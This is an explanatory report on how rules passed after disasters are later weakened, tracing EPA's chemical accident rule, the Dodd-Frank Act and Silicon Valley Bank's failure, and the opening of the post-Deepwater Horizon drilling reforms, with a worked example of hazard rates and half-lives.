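# How long regulation passed after disasters lasts

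## What does it mean for a rule passed after a disaster to weaken?

In 2013 a fertilizer plant exploded in West, Texas, and killed 15 people. In January 2017 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted new accident-prevention requirements for plants that handle dangerous chemicals. The agency dropped or loosened many of those requirements in 2019 under President Trump, and restored many of them in 2024 under President Biden. In February 2026, with Trump back in office, it proposed to cut them again.

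EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026) gives the dates, and a 2019 report in Carrier Management, a trade magazine for insurers, traced the 2017 rule to the explosion. Governments often pass strict rules after a disaster, and later governments often amend, postpone, repeal or stop enforcing them. A post-disaster rule here means a statute, agency rule or reorganisation that a government adopts mainly in response to a particular disaster or crisis. Weakening means any later change in text or practice that lowers what the rule requires, from a narrower scope to full repeal. How fast rules weaken matters to lawyers and political scientists, and to people who forecast the risks of artificial intelligence, because some of their forecasts assume that society will grow more careful after an incident.

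### Who can undo what

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. Congress wrote the statute behind the chemical rule, section 112(r)(7) of the Clean Air Act, in 1990. EPA cannot change it. Only Congress can, by passing another law that the president signs or by overriding a veto. A court can strike a statute down, but only if it conflicts with the Constitution. Congress did step in once, in 1999, when it limited public access to companies' estimates of what an accident would do beyond the factory fence, according to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* (2026), a legal briefing. The reversals of 2017 to 2026 did not change the section.

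An agency writes a rule under powers that a statute gives it, and if Congress has authorised the rule, it binds the public as a statute does, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025) explains. But the agency can later rewrite the rule, and Congress or the courts can undo it.

Departmental orders are even easier to reverse. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar issued an order splitting the offshore drilling regulator, which separated the officials who enforce safety rules from those who lease the seabed. The order, which survives in amended form as the Interior Department's *Establishment of the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management* (2011), was to remain in effect until "amended, superseded, or revoked". In July 2026 a later secretary, Doug Burgum, put leasing and safety back into one bureau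 with the department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, which took effect when he signed it. He could not have rewritten the drilling regulations this way, because under the order's terms laws and regulations prevail where they conflict with it.

A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company or industry group has no legal duty to keep. It can drop the promise at any time without giving a reason. The main consequence is damage to its reputation, though a company that misled its customers may face a lawsuit.

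### The forms that weakening takes

Repeal is the most visible form, and probably not the most common. The others are easier to recognise with a case attached:

- Repeal. In 2015 the US Transportation Department required electronically controlled brakes on oil trains, after a crude-oil train had killed 47 people in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The first Trump administration rescinded the requirement, Carrier Management reported.
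- Narrowed scope or a raised threshold. The 2017 chemical rule called for outside audits after accidents. One option in the 2026 proposal would call for them only at plants with two or more reportable accidents in five years, according to the law firm briefing Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements* (2026).
- Postponed deadline. In June 2017 EPA delayed the chemical rule that it had adopted five months earlier.
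- Mandated rule never written. In the Dodd-Frank Act, its 2010 response to the financial crisis, Congress gave regulators nine months to write limits on risky bonus schemes at financial firms. They were still circulating proposals in 2024.
- Waivers. By May 2019 the offshore safety bureau had reportedly granted 1,700 exceptions to its own well control rule, a figure that appears in Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule* (2026).
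- Non-enforcement, where the rule stays in force on paper while waivers, missing inspections or missing penalties reduce its effect. A 2024 rule on the money that offshore companies must guarantee for removing old equipment took effect that June, yet the Interior Department never fully implemented it before proposing a looser one, according to Mondaq's *BOEM Proposed Rule Includes Significant Changes To 2024 Financial Assurance Regulations* (2026). (No disaster prompted this rule, but the mechanism is the same.)
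- Budget or staff cuts. The Interior Department's 2027 budget plan would shrink the newly merged offshore regulator, if Energy Central's *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*, a short digest of a news report, has it right.
- Expiry. A sunset clause ends a law or rule on a set date unless someone renews it. The audit option in EPA's 2026 proposal comes with one of ten years.
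- Drift. The text stays the same while the world changes, so that the rule covers less of the risk. EPA first listed the chemicals under its accident programme in 1994; if plants moved to equally dangerous substances that the list leaves out, the programme would shrink with no change to any requirement.

Drift is a slightly awkward fit with the others because no official decides on it. Like waivers, thin budgets and unwritten rules, it leaves the text of a rule unchanged, so any study that counts amendments and repeals gives a lower limit on how much rules weaken.

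### How a US agency rule comes undone

An agency ordinarily makes or changes a rule through notice and comment. It publishes a proposal, takes public comments, and then publishes a final rule with its reasons. To undo a rule, it must generally repeat this process, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025). Courts also expect a "reasoned explanation" for the change, according to Davis Noll and Revesz's *Regulation in Transition* (2019), and if the old rule rested on factual findings, the agency has to explain why it now disregards them.

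All this takes time and staff. EPA announced in March 2025 that it would reconsider the chemical rule and published its proposal in February 2026. It had still not finished by August 7, judging by Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026). Davis Noll and Revesz add that once companies have bought equipment to comply, repealing a rule gives up its benefits without recovering the money, which makes the repeal harder to justify as policy and to defend in court.

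An agency can skip the comment stage for "good cause", when following it would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest. Agencies can use this exception to regulate quickly after an accident. *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, 2026) quotes a decision in which the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agency rules, confined the exception to emergencies. But an administration can also try to use it to repeal rules. The White House (2025) told agencies in a memorandum to repeal "facially unlawful" regulations without notice and comment wherever the exception allows.

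Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress can overturn a rule quickly if both chambers pass a one-sentence resolution of disapproval and the president signs it. The Senate needs only a simple majority after at most ten hours of debate, so a minority cannot block the vote by filibuster. The period for using these procedures is short, but it restarts in the next session for rules that reached Congress near the end of the last one. The rules most at risk are therefore the late rules of a president whose party has just lost power. The law treats a disapproved rule as if it had never taken effect, and the agency may not issue one that is "substantially the same" unless Congress passes a law permitting it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* (2026) reports that 43 rules have been overturned, all but one of them since 2017.

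EPA published its 2017 chemical rule a week before Trump first took office, well within the period when Congress could have disapproved it. If Congress had done so, EPA could hardly have brought so much of the rule back in 2024. EPA was able to because the agency itself had repealed the rule. Congress can also overturn a rule by passing an ordinary law, or forbid an agency to spend money on carrying it out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*.

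Courts can weaken rules or protect them. In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), another federal appeals court, sided with several states against a rule on cooking appliances because the Energy Department had issued it without prior notice or comment. In 2018, according to EPA's website, the D.C. Circuit struck down EPA's postponement of the chemical rule. But companies had until 2021 or 2022 to meet that rule's main duties, and EPA rescinded many of those duties in December 2019, so the rule's defenders still lost most of what they were defending.

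An agency can also weaken a rule by declining to defend it in court. When companies or states sue over a rule that a new administration also dislikes, the agency may ask the court for an abeyance, a hold on the case while officials reconsider the rule. If the court has already suspended the rule, the suspension continues, as happened with the Clean Power Plan, President Obama's limits on carbon emissions from power stations. Even if the rule stays in force, Davis Noll and Revesz point out, the agency avoids a judgment upholding it, which would make repeal harder to justify. An agency may go further and tell the court that it agrees with the challengers, and then the rule survives only if someone else steps in to defend it.

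### Hazard rates, half-lives and censored cases

The 2017 chemical rule lasted nearly three years on paper, from January 2017 to December 2019. But Mondaq found that only one of its duties, coordinating emergency response with local authorities, had begun to apply in that time, so most of the rule was not in effect during those years. The duties that EPA restored in 2024 mostly begin in May 2027, and the agency may remove them before then. A statistic on the lifetime of rules therefore depends on when the researcher starts measuring and whether a rule that comes back counts as lost.

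An invented example helps explain the three main terms. A researcher spends five years following ten rules that governments adopted in the same year. Governments weaken one rule in the first year, one in the second and one in the fourth. The other seven are still intact when the study ends.

The hazard rate is the chance that a rule still intact is weakened in the next year. It is 1 in 10 in the first year and 1 in 9 in the second, because only nine rules are still intact. The average rate is the three weakenings divided by the sum of the rules intact at the start of each year (10 + 9 + 8 + 8 + 7 = 42), or about 7 percent a year.

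The half-life is the time until half of a group of rules is gone. If the hazard rate stays at 7 percent a year, the share intact after *t* years is 0.93 to the power *t*, which falls to one half after ln 0.5 / ln 0.93, or about nine and a half years. The term can also mean the time until half of one rule's effect is gone. These two half-lives can differ a good deal. In 2019 the Interior Department rewrote about a fifth of the offshore well control rule, which in a yes-or-no count is one weakened rule, the same as a full repeal.

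The seven intact rules are censored cases, which means the researcher knows only that each has lasted at least five years. Leaving them out would underestimate how long rules last, because the three weakened rules lasted roughly one, two and four years, an average of a little over two, while the other seven have already lasted more than twice that long. Treating the seven as permanent would overestimate it.

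The half-life of nine and a half years is also an extrapolation, since nobody in the example watched the rules for longer than five years. It assumes that old rules are as likely to weaken as new ones, and the point about equipment already bought gives a reason to doubt that. If the hazard rate drops to 2 percent after the fifth year, the same observations give a half-life of about 22 years.

### Correction and loss

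Weakening, as defined above, refers only to the direction of a change, and a requirement can be lowered for good reasons. Dan Bosch of the American Action Forum, a Republican-aligned think tank, was quoted in Carrier Management defending some of the Trump rollbacks because regulators had gone further than they needed to and now had more information. This is plausible for an emergency rule that an agency issues without outside input. It's less convincing for the chemical rule, which EPA finished more than three years after the explosion. EPA did issue that rule in the last days of a presidency, and a Congressional Research Service (2025) note mentions the worry that such rules are of lower quality. But the note also cites a 2012 report that attributed most of them to agencies hurrying to finish work before the handover.

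To tell correction from loss, it helps to ask whether the change lowers the protection the rule requires and whether the agency claimed new evidence for it. If protection stays the same, the change is only a revision. EPA argues, for instance, that some of the chemical duties duplicate a federal workplace safety standard, and removing a true duplicate would not lower protection. If protection falls, the change is a loss when the agency offers no new evidence. It may be a correction when the agency points to something it has learned since adopting the rule, but that evidence needs checking.

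The question about evidence is easy to satisfy for changes made through notice and comment, because the law requires the agency to give reasons and it will nearly always find some. The question is more useful for the other routes. Congress doesn't have to give reasons for a disapproval resolution, and a budget cut or a missed deadline often comes with no reasons related to safety. The opposing party's later actions are another clue. When Biden's Interior Department reviewed the 2019 changes to the well control rule, it reversed some and found that the revised rule still contained many provisions that help safety, which suggests that part of the rewrite was defensible on its merits.

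EPA's 2026 proposal would clearly lower required protection. As evidence for the change, according to Holland & Knight, the agency cites a fall in reportable accidents from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. The main duties of the 2017 rule never applied during those years, so they cannot have caused the fall, which gives some support to EPA's view that the older, lighter programme was working. But the fall doesn't show how many of the remaining 81 accidents the extra duties would have prevented. EPA also wants to remove burdens where no specific data show that the current rule "would reduce or has reduced accidental releases". There cannot yet be data on what the rule has reduced for duties that begin in May 2027, and the same would be true of any rule that an agency kept postponing.

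## What became of the Dodd-Frank Act?

The Dodd-Frank Act, signed by President Obama in July 2010, was Congress's main response to the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. It is a statute, so regulators could not rewrite it as EPA rewrote the chemical rule. Congress cut parts of it in 2014, 2018 and 2025, but most of the Act is still law. Regulators have also loosened several of the agency rules that carry it out. Law professors John Coffee and Roberta Romano disagree about whether crisis laws weaken over time or accumulate, and Dodd-Frank offers some evidence for both views.

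### What Congress ordered, and what came from Basel

The Act created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) to write and enforce rules on mortgages, credit cards and other consumer loans. It made lenders check that mortgage borrowers could repay. Its Volcker Rule barred banks from most trading for their own profit. It required most standard swaps, which are contracts to exchange one stream of payments for another, to go through clearing houses that collect collateral from both sides. It also gave the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, the power to wind down a large financial company that is failing.

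Section 165 caused most of the later trouble. It required the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, to apply stricter standards to every bank holding company (a company that owns a bank) with assets of $50 billion or more. The standards included a plan for winding the company down, a risk committee, a buffer of assets that are easy to sell, and stress tests (Woodall, Eitel and colleagues, 2018, *“Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act” is Enacted*). Stress tests calculate whether a bank's capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything, would survive a severe recession.

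Other rules that followed the same crisis came from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors from the main economies. It agreed on a package called Basel III in 2010 and settled the last part in 2017. The committee's agreements don't apply to American banks until the Fed, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, write them into agency rules. Basel III introduced the liquidity coverage ratio, which measures whether a bank holds enough easily sold assets to cover 30 days of withdrawals under stress. It also introduced the extra capital requirement for global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), the few whose failure could damage the world economy.

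The two sets overlap because the Fed used section 165 to apply some Basel requirements. Only Congress can alter section 165, but the three agencies can lower a Basel requirement through notice and comment. The 2023 to 2026 dispute over capital requirements is mostly about Basel, and its outcome will not change the text of Dodd-Frank.

### The swaps provision and the missing pay rule

Under Section 716, the "push-out" provision, banks that dealt in swaps would lose deposit insurance and emergency Fed loans unless they moved their riskier swaps into a separate affiliate with its own capital. The aim was to stop taxpayers from backing the trading. Opponents replied that the risk would only move to companies that supervisors watched less closely.

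In December 2014 Congress repealed nearly all of section 716, leaving it in place only for some swaps tied to pools of loans. The repeal was a few lines in a year-end spending bill that the government needed to stay open, so a member who wanted to save the section had to vote against funding most of the government. Regulators had given banks until July 2015 to comply, so most of the section was law for almost four and a half years but never took effect.

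Section 956, which ordered six agencies to agree on a rule limiting risky bonuses within nine months, by April 2011, is still law. The agencies published proposals in 2011 and 2016, and some of them tried again in 2024, but none became final. A headline in ABA Banking Journal's *Fed commissions independent review of Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026) reports that the FDIC has withdrawn a proposed rule on executive pay, which is probably this one.

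When an agency never writes a rule that the Act requires, the rule's opponents don't have to win a vote, or publish reasons and defend them in court. That is much easier for them than a repeal, and harder for anyone else to notice.

### The 2018 Act

The Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act made the largest change to Dodd-Frank. It passed the Senate by 67 to 31 in March 2018 and the House by 258 to 159 in May, and President Trump signed it two days after the House vote. Republicans held only 51 Senate seats, so at least 16 of the Senate votes in favor came from outside the party.

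The Act raised the line at which stricter supervision is automatic from $50 billion to $250 billion. What happened in between depended on size:

| Assets of the holding company | Under the 2010 Act | Under the 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion to $100 billion | All the stricter standards | A risk committee only |
| $100 billion to $250 billion | All the stricter standards | A periodic stress test by the Fed, plus any other standard the Fed chooses to apply |
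| $250 billion or more, and any G-SIB | All the stricter standards | All the stricter standards |

The Fed kept the power to apply any of the old standards to one or all of the companies in the middle band. Woodall and colleagues explain that to do so, the Fed must issue an order or go through notice and comment, and must find that the standard is appropriate for financial stability or for the safety of the companies concerned. Most of the strict standards had applied to these banks by default before 2018, but afterwards applied only if the Fed acted. The 2018 Act also required the Fed to tailor standards to a company's size and riskiness, which had previously been optional.

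The rest of the Act made smaller changes. It ended the stress tests that Dodd-Frank had required companies with under $250 billion in assets to run on themselves. It exempted banks with under $10 billion in assets and little trading from the Volcker Rule, and gave small lenders an easier way to satisfy the mortgage rule. It also added a few consumer protections, such as free credit freezes.

Supporters of the new law argued that Congress and the regulators had overcorrected after the crisis. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act (P.L. 115-174)*, they believed the law gave targeted relief from burdensome rules and would help the economy grow. They could also point out that the House had passed a far more sweeping bill, the Financial CHOICE Act, in June 2017. Opponents said the law cut important safeguards for the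 benefit of large and profitable banks.

The researchers found little evidence of overcorrection in mortgages, the area they examined most closely. There was no consensus that the post-crisis rules had restricted lending unduly, because it is hard to separate a rule's effect from the effects of house prices, demand and demographics. By the test in the previous section, raising the threshold lowered the required protection, and Congress did not have to show new evidence that less protection was enough. Raising it was not necessarily a mistake, because a regional lender with $60 billion in assets poses a different kind of danger from JPMorgan Chase. Even Barney Frank, the Democrat whose name the 2010 Act carries, had come to think that $50 billion was too low.

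The 2018 Act left the Fed to rewrite its own rules. In October 2019 the Fed sorted large banks into four categories by size and by measures of risk such as foreign activity and short-term borrowing. Most banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets fell into Category IV, which had the lightest requirements. These banks faced a Fed stress test every two years, and most were exempt from the liquidity coverage ratio. In July 2018 the Fed had already raised the size at which it assigns a bank to its large-bank supervisors from $50 billion to $100 billion.

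### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology and life-science companies and their investors. Its parent tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. Most of the bank's deposits exceeded the FDIC's insurance limit, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022.

On March 8, 2023, Silicon Valley Bank's parent company announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. Managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on March 10, and California's regulator closed the bank that morning.

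The Fed published a review seven weeks later under Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. Its *Executive Summary* blames the bank's directors and managers first. They had breached the bank's own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017, and when a breach came up in 2022 they changed the model's assumptions instead of reducing the risk. They also removed hedges that would have protected the bank against rising rates. Senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns, with no measure of risk. The unwritten section 956 rule was meant to limit this kind of pay scheme, although nobody can know whether it would have changed what these managers did.

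The reviewers criticized the Fed's own supervisors nearly as strongly. SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers, yet it kept a satisfactory rating for management from 2017 through 2021. Supervisors spent more than seven months drafting an informal enforcement agreement, and the bank failed before they delivered it.

Supervision loosened before the rules did. The Fed raised the size at which banks moved to its large-bank supervisors, which delayed tougher treatment of SVB by at least three years. Scheduled supervision hours fell by over 40 percent between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic. Staff also told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before acting. If their account is right, this pressure weakened supervision even though no written policy called for it.

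### What the old rules would have required

Federal Reserve staff also calculated what requirements SVB would have faced without the 2018 Act and the 2019 rules. The most important is the full liquidity coverage ratio, which requires a bank's easily sold assets to equal at least 100 percent of the net withdrawals assumed over 30 days of stress. SVB's ratio would have been about 91 percent in December 2022, a shortfall of roughly $8 billion, and about 83 percent in February 2023, a shortfall of roughly $14 billion. It would have been below 100 percent in every month from March 2022 on, with a low of 73 percent that September.

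Other old requirements would have made less difference. SVB would have had to count the unrealised losses on some of its bonds, which would have cut its main capital ratio from 12.1 to 10.4 percent, still well above the minimum. It would have passed the other Basel liquidity test, on stable funding, and the extra leverage test. It would have taken its first Fed stress test in 2020. Under the new rules the first one was due in 2024, a year after the bank failed.

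The missing $8 billion or $14 billion would almost certainly not have saved the bank once the run had begun. The published figures imply that the formula assumed net withdrawals of $80 billion to $90 billion over a month, but SVB's depositors took out or tried to take out some $140 billion in two days. RegReport's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes Barr's team, who conceded that stricter requirements ["may not have prevented the firm's failure"], though they thought the bank would have been more resilient.

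The old rule had a better chance of helping earlier. SVB would have had to publish its ratio every quarter, so investors and depositors could have seen a problem in 2022, when the bank still had time to sell bonds and raise capital in calmer conditions. SVB might also have changed its behaviour to comply and never shown a shortfall.

The comparison has two weaknesses. SVB had only $212 billion in assets, and the full ratio would have applied to it under the old rules only because its foreign exposure passed $10 billion in 2020. Fed staff acknowledged that the bank might have deliberately stayed below that threshold. SVB was also breaking a regulation still in force, because from July 2022 it repeatedly failed its own internal liquidity stress test. Supervisors treated the shortfall as "operational" instead of demanding an immediate fix, and they might also have failed to act on a breach of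 a stricter rule.

Congress and the Fed loosened different rules. The 2018 Act barely changed the liquidity coverage ratio, except to give certain municipal bonds better treatment. It left the Fed free to apply strict liquidity standards to any bank above $100 billion, and the Fed chose the lighter version in 2019. Congress ended the company-run stress tests that SVB had to conduct every year from 2014 to 2018.

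Signature Bank of New York failed two days after SVB and says much less about the 2018 Act. It had no holding company, so most of the stricter standards never applied to it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174*. (Frank sat on its board.)

### Who disagreed with the 2023 review

Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, backed Barr's recommendations. Patrick McHenry, the Republican chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, agreed that supervisors should pay more attention to liquidity at fast-growing banks but called most of the review a justification of Democrats' existing priorities, according to DW's *Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). The American Action Forum also objected to blaming the 2018 reform.

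Lawyers at Davis Polk, a firm with large banks among its clients, objected more specifically that the review was essentially a self-assessment by supervisory staff, written under extreme time pressure. They gave more weight to a later report by the Fed's inspector general. Barr's cover letter, which the Federal Reserve (2023) published with the review, answers part of this, since he wrote that nobody who had supervised SVB took part. The complaint about time is fair, because seven weeks is not long to settle why a bank failed. The reviewers also warned that dividing the blame among several causes "is quite difficult from a single event."

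The Fed's inspector general reported on SVB's failure in September 2023, as a law amended by Dodd-Frank requires when a bank failure costs the deposit insurance fund a large sum. The report (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023) covered supervision from January 2018 to the failure, including SVB's move from one group of supervisors to another as it grew. The Fed accepted the report's recommendations.

### The second review

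Michelle Bowman, a Fed governor who had voted for the 2019 rules, called for an outside review in June 2023. She became vice chair for supervision in 2025, and in March 2026 she said that the Fed had hired an outside reviewer, the consulting firm Starling. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* says the reason for the new review was that the 2023 team had worked with an "expedited timeframe and limited scope".

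Bowman announced the first findings on September 18 in a speech, *initial findings from independent review of Silicon Valley Bank* (Bowman, 2026). According to *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026), a CNN report carried by NBC Palm Springs, Starling concluded that supervisors knew or should have known of SVB's main weaknesses by March 2022. It attributed their slowness partly to a long-standing fear of acting without certainty and partly to confusion about who had authority to decide. It also concluded that neither the 2018 changes nor any order from Randal Quarles, Barr's predecessor, had caused the delays. Quarles had left the post in October 2021, before the weaknesses became most apparent. The Fed had not released the full report when Bowman spoke.

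There are reasons to treat these findings carefully. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) found that the preliminary version mainly assesses the conclusions of three earlier government reviews. Senator Elizabeth Warren had already asked for an investigation into the hiring of Starling because of the firm's connections to Quarles, and she said the review appeared to "rewrite history". Some policy analysts also doubted the firm's independence, according to American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*, though Starling's founder, Stephen Scott, said he would follow the evidence. Barr also had a stake, since he wanted tighter rules and his review supported them.

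The two reviews mostly agree on supervision. In *الذكاء الاصطناعي وتحسين الرقابة على المصارف*, a newspaper column about both, Seru observes that each shows supervisors acting far too late and points to a deeper bias towards waiting. A supervisor who acts and turns out to be wrong bears the consequences personally, while one who waits may find that the problem has gone away, or that it surfaces too late for anyone to hold him responsible.

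Their disagreement over the 2018 Act is narrower than it appears, because Starling's claim is about why supervisors were slow. Even if it is right, SVB would still have faced a stricter liquidity rule and earlier stress tests under the old regime, because those were written requirements that did not depend on supervisors' willingness to act. Quarles's departure date also matters little here, because the transition periods that pushed SVB's first stress test to 2024 kept running after he left.

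According to The Ritz Herald's *Fed's Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*, Bowman said in an October speech that none of the 54 findings supervisors had issued to SVB since 2019 addressed its core interest-rate and liquidity risks. But Barr's team had recorded six findings on liquidity management from November 2021 and one on interest-rate modelling from November 2022. Bowman may have meant that these findings dealt with the bank's procedures and models and never told it to reduce the exposure itself. If so, her criticism of the supervisors is reasonable, though "none" seems too strong.

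### Capital rules from 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Biden White House asked regulators to restore several requirements that no longer applied to banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets. *The Biden Administration's Fact Sheet on the Regulation of Large Regional Banks*, a post on bankregblog, compares the request with the rules from before 2019. The regulators needed no new law because the 2018 Act had left the Fed its discretion. They never brought back the full liquidity ratio for these banks.

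In July 2023 the three agencies proposed to carry out the last part of Basel III in a way that would have raised big banks' capital requirements by up to 20 percent, according to Portfolio, a Hungarian financial news site. Banks lobbied hard against the plan. Barr outlined a softer version in September 2024, but the agencies adopted neither.

The agencies estimated that Bowman's proposals of March 19, 2026 would instead reduce required capital by 4.8 percent for the largest banks, 5.2 percent for large regional banks and 7.8 percent for smaller ones. A week earlier, she had said that requirements for large banks would fall "by a small amount" (Roland, 2026, *Fed's Bowman says Basel III, G-SIB proposals will decrease bank capital requirements*). That is a fair description of the change from the existing rules, but the largest banks would need about a fifth less capital than the 2023 plan would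 have required at its highest.

This section measures weakening only against existing rules, because the 2023 plan never became one. The plan is still relevant to how long caution lasts. Regulators proposed it in response to the largest bank failures since 2008, and within three years their successors had proposed a cut instead.

In a statement that the Federal Reserve (2026) published with the proposals, Bowman argued that many post-crisis requirements restricted lending and pushed business to less-regulated firms outside banking, without making banks much safer. If lending moves to companies that the rules don't cover, a strict rule can drift, staying intact while it covers less of the risk. Lower capital at the banks doesn't make those other companies any safer, though, and the argument depends on how much lending would return to banks.

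Part of the package would tighten the rules. Banks today hold no capital against credit lines that they can cancel at any time, such as unused credit-card limits. The proposal would make them hold some, by counting 10 percent of the unused amount. Banks have asked the agencies to reconsider, Portfolio reports, while the regulators reply that banks might not cancel the lines in a crisis.

These capital rules were still pending on December 1, 2026, when Bowman told Congress that she expected the Fed to vote on them before the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*). Two weeks earlier, the Fed had asked a court to throw out a lawsuit by the advocacy group Better Markets on the ground that the rules were not final. The suit accuses Bowman of meeting secretly with the heads of big banks to shape the proposals (Perera 2026, *Fed Says Better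 Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*). The agencies finished one small-bank measure in April 2026, adopting changes to the simplified leverage ratio that the 2018 Act had created for banks under $10 billion in assets, according to the Federal Reserve.

Bowman had argued since 2023, as ABA Banking Journal recalled, that regulators needed an outside review of SVB before they decided on a response. But news that the Fed had hired a reviewer came on March 20, 2026, the day after the capital proposals, and the first findings arrived six months later. Most of the March package, however, concerns the Basel framework in general, and little of it depends on why SVB failed.

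### Stress tests and the consumer bureau

The Fed made the stress-test changes final on September 30, 2026, when its board voted 6 to 1 to average each bank's results over two years and to ask for public comment every year on its scenarios and models (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The annual test for banks above $250 billion, which Dodd-Frank requires, continues. The Fed's own rule determines how the results feed into a bank's capital requirement, so the Fed could change that without Congress.

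It's hard to say whether these changes weaken the stress tests. Averaging lowers a bank's requirement after a bad result and raises it after a good one, so the effects should roughly cancel out over time. Publishing the models and scenarios is more questionable. Banks have long complained, with some justification, that the Fed set their capital with a formula they could not inspect. But a bank that knows the test in advance can arrange its portfolio to pass, which makes the result a weaker guide to how it would fare in an unforeseen recession.

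Congress has cut the funding available to the consumer bureau. Dodd-Frank had protected the bureau from yearly budget fights by letting it draw money from the Fed, up to 12 percent of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. In July 2025 Congress lowered the limit to 6.5 percent in President Trump's large tax and spending law. The law went through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, and the vice president cast the tie-breaking vote there. The bureau's legal powers stayed the same, but it can use fewer of them with a little over half the money available.

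By then Congress had also used the Congressional Review Act against the bureau. In November 2017 it overturned a rule that would have stopped financial companies from using arbitration clauses to block group lawsuits. In May 2018 it overturned the bureau's guidance on car loans arranged through dealers, and in May 2025 its rules on overdraft fees and on the supervision of digital payment companies. The Act bars the bureau from reissuing any of these in substantially the same form.

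The Fed is also considering whether to adjust the fixed dollar thresholds in its own rules every five years, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). A fixed threshold drifts in the opposite direction from the chemical list. It makes a rule stricter without a vote, because economic growth and inflation push more banks past a line such as $100 billion each year. Adjusting the threshold would look like loosening the rule, but it would mostly keep the rule as strict as it was when written.

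### What was left in December 2026

The table sorts the act's main provisions by their status at the start of December 2026. "Intact" means none of the three cuts by Congress removed the requirement.

| Requirement | Origin | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter standards for banks of $250 billion or more | Dodd-Frank | Intact, with changes to how the Fed runs stress tests |
| FDIC power to wind down financial giants | Dodd-Frank | Intact |
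| Clearing of standard swaps | Dodd-Frank | Intact |
| Stricter standards for banks of $50 billion to $250 billion | Dodd-Frank | Narrowed in 2018 and 2019 |
| Stress tests that companies run on themselves | Dodd-Frank | Narrowed in 2018 to companies of $250 billion or more |
| Volcker Rule | Dodd-Frank | Narrowed in 2018, when most small banks became exempt |
| Check that mortgage borrowers can repay | Dodd-Frank | Narrowed in 2018 for small lenders |
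| Consumer bureau | Dodd-Frank | Powers intact, funding limit nearly halved in 2025 |
| Liquidity coverage ratio | Basel | Narrowed in 2019 |
| Extra capital for G-SIBs | Basel | In force, with a cut proposed in 2026 |
| Last part of Basel III | Basel | Unfinished, with a Fed vote expected in December 2026 |
| Limits on risky bonuses | Dodd-Frank | Unfinished since 2011 |
| Swaps push-out | Dodd-Frank | Repealed in 2014, except for some swaps tied to pools of loans |

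A study that recorded only the first cut would give Dodd-Frank a lifetime of about four and a half years, which is badly misleading because the provision Congress removed in 2014 was a small part of the law. A study that recorded only full repeal would treat the Act as a censored case, not yet repealed after more than 16 years, and would miss the partial changes made in that time.

Congress has not reversed any of the three cuts, even when Democrats controlled both chambers and the presidency in 2021 and 2022, or after SVB failed. EPA, by contrast, restored much of the chemical rule in about four years. Statutes are hard to pass, which has kept both the cuts and most of the 2010 text in place.

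## What became of the offshore drilling reforms after Deepwater Horizon?

On April 20, 2010, a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, killing 11 people and destroying Transocean's Deepwater Horizon rig. BP took 87 days to cap the well, and by then more than 130 million gallons of oil had probably escaped. *Rollback*, a 2018 analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, collects much of what investigators found. The device meant to seal the well could not reliably cut the drill pipe the crew generally used. Transocean had altered the device's plumbing without properly recording the change, and for almost ten days nobody noticed that the diagrams were wrong. Federal regulators had approved BP's spill plan for the Gulf, which wrongly included walruses among the local wildlife. A presidential commission also criticized the government for having one agency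 both lease the seabed and enforce the safety rules.

The Interior Department responded by tightening the rules on wells and breaking up the Minerals Management Service, which had handled both leasing and safety. Later administrations have loosened a small part of the well rules, and in 2026 the department put leasing and safety back under one agency.

### What the 2016 rule required

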